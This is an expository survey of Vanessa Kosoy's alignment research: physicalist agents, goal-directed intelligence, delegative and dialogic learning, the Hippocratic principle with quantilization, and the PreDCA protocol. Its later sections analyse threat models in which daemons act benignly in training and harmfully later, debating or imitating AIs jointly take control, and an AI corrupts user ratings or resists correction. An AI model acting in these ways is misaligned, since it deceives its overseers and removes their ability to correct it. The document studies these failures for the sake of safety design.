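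Kosoy also gives a draft definition of learning for physicalist agents. Traps prevent such an agent from learning about the physical universe in general, but with enough computing power it can learn about mathematics. In the draft, a "Learner" runs experiments on a "Simulator" and then writes a program for a "Controller", the only part that interacts with the outside world. The definition ignores the side effects of the experiments, including any harm to simulated minds, because an agent that took these into account could not experiment freely. Kosoy argues that the experiments are unlikely to produce anything able to attack the outside world, because the Learner receives no outside data while they run.

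The theory's current name, Formal Computational Realism, is closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy. The nearest positions there are ontic structural realism, which holds that the world fundamentally consists of structure, and Luciano Floridi's information realism. The old name was also misleading, because under this theory a description of physics is meaningless without beliefs about computations, which one could call a rejection of physicalism.

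### Counting copies

If the universe can run an agent's program in several places, the agent may wonder whether it should expect to find itself where there are more copies. Philosophers call such questions anthropics. For a physicalist agent, the universe either runs its program on a given input or doesn't, and the number of copies has no meaning. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy defends this by arguing that there is no clear point at which two copies become one. Two servers running the same AI look like two copies, even side by side in one room, but it is less clear how to count a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors, or one that has thicker wires.

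One entry is about what robots should learn to expect when their environment can copy them, with the number of copies taken as given. The robots are otherwise ordinary learning agents. If a certain observation always leads to ten copies of the robot that makes it, a robot picked at random later will probably remember making that observation, even if it is physically rare.

Kosoy claimed that in general no single Bayesian hypothesis predicts what the average robot remembers, and first supported this with a two-state example. A robot in state s₀ becomes a robot in s₁, and a robot in s₁ becomes two robots, one in each state. After two steps, half of the robots remember the sequence s₀s₁s₀. After three, a third have memories that begin this way. The probabilities keep shifting, but Kosoy later noticed that they converge. When there are finitely many states and only one possible action, a Bayesian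 description exists, so the example does not prove the claim.

The replacement has three actions:

- Action a duplicates every robot in s₀ and leaves robots in s₁ alone.
- Action b duplicates every robot in s₁ and leaves robots in s₀ alone.
- Action c sends each robot to s₀ or s₁ with probability ½.

Suppose all the robots alternate c with a. Each c splits them evenly, and the next a doubles those in s₀, so two thirds of the resulting robots remember that c took them to s₀. If they alternate c with b, only one third do. The apparent probability of arriving in s₀ therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards.

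This makes the problem Newcomb-like, and infra-Bayesian agents can handle it with the Nirvana trick from the previous section. In the hypothesis they learn, Murphy picks a time and guesses the robots' policy, simulates the whole population up to that time, and then plays out the history of one random robot. A robot that departs from the guessed policy reaches Nirvana. Kosoy expected robots that learn this hypothesis to get close to the best possible average utility, but had not verified this.

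The same reasoning works for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so Kosoy compares methods of counting minds to frames of reference in physics. An agent can be rational under all of these methods at once. This brings the entry closer to the physicalist view, since neither requires a correct way to count minds.

### A single quantum world

In quantum mechanics, a formula called the Born rule gives the probability of each result when we measure one property of a system. But some properties, such as position and momentum, can't be measured together, and the theory gives no joint probabilities for them. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of reality.

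Kosoy proposes a hypothesis with one world, in which every measurable property has a definite value. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each property separately, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the properties are correlated. Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is that the universe runs the fewest programs. The agent therefore acts as if the universe runs only the computations needed to get each property's probabilities right. Kosoy believes this reproduces the usual predictions.

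There is normally only one copy of each observer, but there can be several in an experiment where people put themselves in the position of Schrödinger's cat. The correlations between distant places can rule out a local account, but Kosoy told Filan that the theory appears to remain compatible with special relativity. The older de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, in which particles always have definite positions, is neither local nor compatible with special relativity.

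Kosoy called the work very preliminary in that 2022 interview, and by then had worked out the proof in detail only for simple cases. The argument also uses monotonicity, which the later version of the theory drops. The conservative bridge transform may fill the gap, because it too counts only the programs that must run.

### What makes a program an agent

Most of the programs that a universe runs are not agents. Kosoy looked for a way to tell from a system's policy alone whether it pursues a goal. Every policy is optimal for some prior and utility function, so optimality in this sense can't distinguish agents from other programs. The utility function can reward whatever the policy does, in which case even a rock would count as a perfectly rational agent whose goal is to lie still. Alternatively, the prior can assign a high probability to disaster if the policy does anything else.

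Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, therefore charges for complicated goals and beliefs. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(\pi')\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

The left side means that π′ does at least as well as π. C measures complexity in bits by combining the length of a program with the logarithms of the time and memory needed to generate its output and use it. The reference prior ζ₀ gives more complex environments less weight, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀. So g is the number of bits by which the complexity of any policy that does at least as well as π must exceed that of the goal and beliefs combined. If the goal takes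 100 bits, the beliefs take 50, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 1,000, then g is at least 850.

One commenter objected that we can always turn a policy into a reward function by paying the agent only while it does exactly what the policy would do. This adds only a small wrapper to the policy, so every policy seems to have a cheap explanation as the pursuit of a goal. Kosoy replied that this explanation is expensive by the measure. Since π does as well as itself, the definition implies that

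$$g\ \le\ C(\pi)-C(U)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta).$$

The contrived reward contains a copy of the policy, so C(U) is about equal to C(π) and g is at most about 0. A large g requires a goal much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it. Winning at chess may be such a goal, since the rules are short but playing well is hard.

Kosoy first thought the definition had to include computing time, but corrected this in an edit. The phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is hardly longer than descriptions of U and ζ, so it seemed that g couldn't be large if it was based on program length alone. But the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, even though it consists of computable hypotheses, so there may be no program of any length that matches the best policy for it. Another advantage of g is that changing the programming language used to measure complexity shifts it by at most a constant.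 An older measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, depends so heavily on this choice that in some languages its most intelligent agent repeats one action forever because it expects any other action to lead to hell.

Kosoy conjectured that high intelligence rarely arises by chance and, more importantly, that intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Under the second conjecture, if a policy has very high g for two different pairs of goal and prior, a policy that is optimal for one pair would be nearly optimal for the other. It would then matter little which pair an observer attributed to the agent.

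This would limit an argument by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and reasoning errors. A commenter replied that even if the conjecture were true, two different utility functions could still lead to the same behaviour. Kosoy answered that the aim is to act well according to the unknown goal, not to identify it. Copying the observed agent is enough if it is already optimal, but a machine with more computing power should be able to do better than a person by the person's own standards. Kosoy added that the formal statement of the conjecture is probably false, though another version might work. The complexity penalty excludes the contrived rewards, but the thread does not prove that only one goal, or a family of nearly equivalent ones, remains.

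In the physicalist setting, the evidence includes more than outward behaviour, because an agent's policy also covers the programs it runs on its envelope. Kosoy compares these programs to conscious thoughts. Establishing that an agent exists requires checking that the universe runs both the agent's source code and the computations the agent appears to run on the envelope.

A separate entry defines agents by their influence. If a system could bring about either of two outcomes but chooses between them by coin flip, it gives up some of its influence. A system that never does this must behave, to any desired accuracy, as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. This doesn't restrict a system that influences only its own actions, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Kosoy therefore suggests counting only influence over distant parts of the world or, in the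 physicalist theory, over which computations the universe runs.

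## Proposed ways to align an AI with its user

An agent can't safely learn which actions are traps by trial and error, because it can't recover from entering one. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019), the agent learns from an advisor instead. At each step, it either chooses an action itself or delegates to the advisor and observes what the advisor does. Most earlier regret bounds either assumed an environment without traps or divided time into episodes and ignored lasting damage from previous ones. Episodic algorithms tend to enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable in surgery or when flying a spacecraft.

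The advisor doesn't have to be very good, but it must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation it must have a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. On a slot machine with ten safe arms, an advisor that pulls arms at random meets both conditions for any ε below 1/10, but it earns only the average reward, so the agent can't just delegate forever.

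The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps show which hypothesis is true.

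With utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead therefore has a regret bound one-tenth as large and makes about ten times as many delegations. The constant in the regret bound grows roughly as N^(3/2), and the theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

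This agent sees its reward at every step. An AI that serves a user often can't, because it may be unable to observe what the user values and can ask only so often. Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that no agent can learn to solve some of these problems. Suppose two actions lead to states that look identical, and the agent knows only that one state is worth 1 and the other 0. No experiment can reveal which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent's regret stays at ½ however long it tries.

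The essay therefore lets rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could detect. It describes a state by the probabilities of everything the agent might later observe under each way of acting. The reward must be a continuous function of this description, and the reward for an even chance of two states must be the average of their rewards. For every such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the experiment's start. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh a ball.

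The essay proves a regret bound when these experiments have a limited expected length and there are no traps. Since an agent's own death is usually a trap, the theorem doesn't cover a bodyguard robot that should sometimes step in front of a bullet. The essay suggests adding an advisor to handle such cases, provided the agent has a safe way to estimate its reward.

### Asking the user questions

A user who advises an AI only by acting reveals little about their beliefs and values. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI asks the user about these directly. The goal is a "subjective regret bound", which guarantees that a patient AI does nearly as well as possible, judged by those beliefs and values.

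Each question has two parts. The first uses a formal language to refer to the AI's model of the world, which covers the environment, the user's values and anything that might manipulate the user or corrupt the answers. For instance, the AI might ask how probable a formal sentence is. Few users could read such a sentence, so the second part is an explanation in ordinary language. The user accepts or rejects the explanation, and then answers if they can. Once the user and the AI agree on simple concepts, the AI can use them to explain more complicated ones. The AI must also argue against its own explanations, to guard against misleading ones.

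Kosoy assumes a single, imperfect user, whose answers may have three kinds of fault:

- If answers are incomplete, the theory compares the AI with an agent that knows only the answers the user could give.
- If answers change, later ones replace earlier ones. The AI waits to ask for a firm answer until it must take an irreversible step that depends on it, and then describes the trade-offs. If the user changes their mind even after that, the AI recovers as well as it still can.
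- If answers contradict each other, the AI explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it.

In a later entry, Kosoy returns to users who change over time. Such a user has no single prior against which to measure regret, so she proposes a theory of beliefs that are inconsistent over time, like the existing theory of inconsistent preferences.

Another variant gives a small prior probability to the hypothesis that all the AI's assumptions are wrong and it should shut down immediately. The AI shuts down if it assigns a high enough probability that the user would confirm this hypothesis at some future time when nothing has corrupted their judgement. This doesn't help if the user would realize the assumptions were wrong only after a catastrophe.

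A commenter said the design has many parts and might benefit from a proof that it is the answer to some formal question. Kosoy was not sure alignment could be reduced to simple assumptions, because it involves so many aspects of the world.

### Doing no worse than the user alone

The Hippocratic principle is much closer to a single requirement. It says that, by the user's own beliefs, running the AI should be no worse in expectation than leaving the user to handle things alone. Someone who has such an AI then loses nothing by running it instead of looking for a better design, since continuing to look is one of the things they could do alone. In symbols, for every time T at which we might measure the outcome,

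$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\left[\left(V^{\text{user}}_\upsilon(T)-V^{\text{AI}}_\upsilon(T)\right)_+\right]\le\delta.$$

Here υ ranges over the universes that the AI considers possible, ζ is its prior over them, and δ is a small number. The two values are what the user in that universe would expect with the user in control and with the AI in control. The plus sign replaces negative differences with zero, so the AI can't make up for harming one possible user by helping another. If one user would lose 1 under the AI's control and another, equally likely user would gain 10, the left side is ½.

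An AI could satisfy this by always leaving control to the user. To do better, Kosoy has the AI predict what the user might do and how the user would then rate their chances of success. If the AI took the action that led to the highest rating, it might find a way to corrupt the rating. A commenter gives the example of a cannabis brownie, which makes the user more confident but less likely to succeed.

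Quantilization limits this risk. For example, the AI could draw five actions at random, each with the probability that the user would take it, and choose the one that leads to the best rating. If the user would eat the brownie 1% of the time, the AI chooses it at most 5% of the time, however high the resulting rating.

More generally, suppose that the user's own policy leads to corrupted feedback with probability ε, and the AI picks at random from the best fraction φ of the user's possible actions. In the worst case, that fraction includes all the corrupting actions, and leaving out the other actions multiplies the probability of corruption by 1/φ. The risk is therefore at most ε/φ, which is again 5% when ε is 1% and φ is one fifth.

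This bound is of little use for a hard task as a whole. The protocol counts corruption as failure, so the user's reported chance of failure is an upper limit on ε. If the user expects to fail with probability 60%, then ε/φ is 300%, which guarantees nothing. But the same user may see only a 0.1% chance of failing within the next day. The AI can take over for that day with a risk of at most 0.5%, then hand back control and check the user's new report. If the short-term risk is still low, it can repeat the process, making gradual progress towards success.

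Kosoy later added that this protocol was not entirely right and linked to a better version. The ε/φ bound still holds because it follows from quantilization itself.

One commenter objected that the AI seems limited to situations that the user recognizes as good. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people misjudge, so many of the best moves would work for reasons the user did not understand. Kosoy replied that the user's beliefs can include beliefs about the AI. Someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game has good reason to trust it without understanding it. Quantilization can also help by repeatedly finding positions that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach. This should produce much better play than the user's but worse play than an unconstrained program's, so such an AI might not be able to compete with an unaligned one.

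The commenter also worried that an AI could pursue a drastic goal of its own through many small steps that each seemed acceptable. Kosoy answered that in each short manoeuvre the AI aims only for a high rating from the user at the end, with no long-term goal. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the approach then relies heavily on the ratings, so a user who honestly misjudges their prospects could be led astray without any corruption.

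The principle also gives a more definite meaning to corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let its designers modify it. Designers want this in case they have built the AI wrongly, but a mistake that ruined its goals might also ruin its corrigibility. Kosoy concludes that the idea makes sense only if we assume the designers got something right. For a Hippocratic AI, the assumption is that it has correct information about the user's behaviour and preferences. To resist an upgrade, it would need a strategy that stayed close to the user's normal behaviour and ended with a favourable report, and such a strategy probably doesn't exist.

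The Hippocratic AI can set φ itself, because the user's reports let it find a value that is guaranteed to improve matters on average. Without such reports, φ is hard to choose, since a large value makes an AI weak and a small one makes it dangerous. A proposal that applies quantilization to debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge, faces this difficulty. The AIs start at a very cautious setting and debate whether to move to a slightly less cautious one, repeating this until the judge says no. The proposal assumes that good arguments are easier to find than words that overwhelm the judge's reason. Kosoy considers this likely, since people won't be able to design such words themselves in the foreseeable future.

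### Daemons, and why debate and imitation fail

Harm can also come from a daemon, a hostile subagent inside the AI. A Cartesian daemon works through the AI's outputs, for example by making good predictions during training and harmful ones later. A non-Cartesian daemon works through the physical side effects of its computations, such as interference with the computer that runs it. Kosoy classifies systems by the attacks they allow:

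| Type of system | Example | Possible dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on artificial data | Learning Go by self-play | Very few |
| Few possible outputs, and use matches training | Telling cats from dogs | Non-Cartesian daemons |
| Many possible outputs, or use differs from training | Language models | Both kinds of daemon |
| Agents | Trading on the stock market | Both kinds, and goals that differ from the user's |

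In an edit, Kosoy corrects the first row by noting that even a system trained on artificial data might contain a hypothesis that infers something about the outside world from the system's past actions.

Having an AI imitate its user can be dangerous, though it may seem safer than giving the AI goals. Suppose an AI predicts what the user would write after working through the same day 1,000 times, each time with notes from the previous round. A hostile AI might take over during any of the simulated days, and the prediction could then include that AI's output. With a 0.1% chance per round and independent rounds, the chance of at least one takeover is about 63%. The entry gives 37%, which is the chance of no takeover. If the predicting AI can predict whether an attack would succeed, all the rounds have the same outcome and the total risk falls to 0.1%.

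A physicalist agent should be harder to mislead with simulations, because it doesn't need long bridge rules. But Kosoy found that debate and imitation become much less safe with physicalist agents whose goals obey the monotonicity principle. In a debate, if one AI minimizes a loss L, its opponent must minimize −L. Suppose the universe runs either a set of programs A or a larger set B that includes all of A. If L is monotonic, then L(B) ≤ L(A). If −L is monotonic too, then L(B) ≥ L(A), so the two are equal. Since every set of programs includes the empty set, L is the same for all of them.

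The debaters therefore can't have opposite goals. Each wants the universe to run its program with input showing that it has won, and the universe can run both programs this way. Their best plan is to take control together and arrange this. Similarly, an imitator would do best to take control and run itself with inputs showing that its predictions were perfect. Making the agents impatient doesn't help, because a program that runs late in physical time counts as much as one that runs early.

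Kosoy's later version of the theory drops monotonicity, so the proof that debaters can't have opposite goals no longer applies. But an agent that cares which computations run might still want to run itself on flattering inputs.

### Finding the user inside each hypothesis

These problems arise because winning a debate or predicting well is only a substitute for what the user wants. Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA) is a protocol in which a physicalist AI works out the user's own goals. It uses the bridge transform to find which programs a universe runs, and goal-directed intelligence to find which are agents and what they want. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI takes four steps:

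1. It looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have acted in a way that kept the AI's program from ever running.
2. It sorts the precursors into humans, harmless others such as animals and earlier AIs, and malign agents. If it finds a malign one, it discards the hypothesis, which probably describes a simulation run by hostile agents.
3. It identifies the user as the human precursor with the closest causal connection to it. The user sees nearly everything that the AI outputs, and the user's actions quickly affect what the AI observes.
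4. It works out the user's goals and pursues them, giving more weight to more probable hypotheses.

An agent whose existence depends on the AI's choices can't be a precursor, so the AI gains nothing by changing the user into someone easier to please or by creating a new person to serve instead.

The test in the first step doesn't cover hypotheses in which Alice certainly builds the AI, because supposing that she doesn't would contradict them. Kosoy proposes also testing vaguer versions of these hypotheses that don't specify whether Alice builds the AI.

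The second step is the defence against daemons. Kosoy argues that a Cartesian daemon must come from one of the AI's hypotheses, and that any plausible physicalist hypothesis containing one will look like a simulation with a malign precursor. The AI discards that hypothesis before it can affect any output. The same step stops a non-Cartesian daemon if the daemon can attack only by getting the AI to run a harmful program on its external computer, since the AI has already discarded the hypotheses that would lead it to run the program.

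A commenter objected that a daemon could also arise outside the hypotheses, in the complicated shortcuts a real AI would use to update its beliefs because it can't check every hypothesis. The daemon might then favour hypotheses that are slightly wrong about the user in ways that serve its own ends. Kosoy replied that the AI would instead use an algorithm that mathematicians had proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. To prevent attacks through side effects, the designers would secure the computer and give the AI a prior under which most, but not all, programs are harmless. This reply applies only to an algorithm that nobody has yet found, and it offers little reassurance about an AI that updates its beliefs in ways its designers don't understand.

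The search for malign precursors may also be avoidable. By Aumann's agreement theorem, two Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy conjectures a physicalist version, in which two agents would reach compatible beliefs if they live in the same universe, have no special place in it, start from similar priors and can each see what the other sees. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to contain a detailed simulation of the user, who should then believe in the simulation too. Every hypothesis the AI came to accept would include the user in the right role, which would rule out a daemon.

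This could fail if a simulation contains only a rough copy of the user, because the AI might not recognize the copy. The theorem might also require the two agents to have similar goals. The argument would then be circular, because the AI is supposed to get its goals from the user.

Kosoy lists three main weaknesses of PreDCA:

- The definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes.
- The AI needs a reliable way to tell humans from malign agents, and there is no concrete plan for building one. It would require knowledge from outside computer science.
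- Once the AI is confident that it has identified its precursors correctly, it defers to the user only as far as the goals it has inferred require. If it has inferred them wrongly, the user may be unable to correct it. Better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger.

Identifying the user by causal connection only partly fixes the second weakness, because hostile simulators might put one of themselves in the user's place. PreDCA can also be combined with the Hippocratic principle to prevent catastrophic mistakes by an AI that has the right goals but knows too little.

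The first version of PreDCA combined the goals of all the human precursors, and the step that singles out the user was added later. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and describes its aim as learning the user's values and acting on them. The name changed again, to Computational Superimitation, when the underlying theory became Formal Computational Realism. The transcartesian agents described in the previous section are a variant for users who don't reason as physicalists.

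The agenda still calls the protocol "hypothesized" and says that any such protocol needs a guarantee that the AI can learn human values from the available information in a practical amount of time. Even a proof that the protocol works would depend on its assumptions being true. The agenda compares this to computer security, where a provably secure system can't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.
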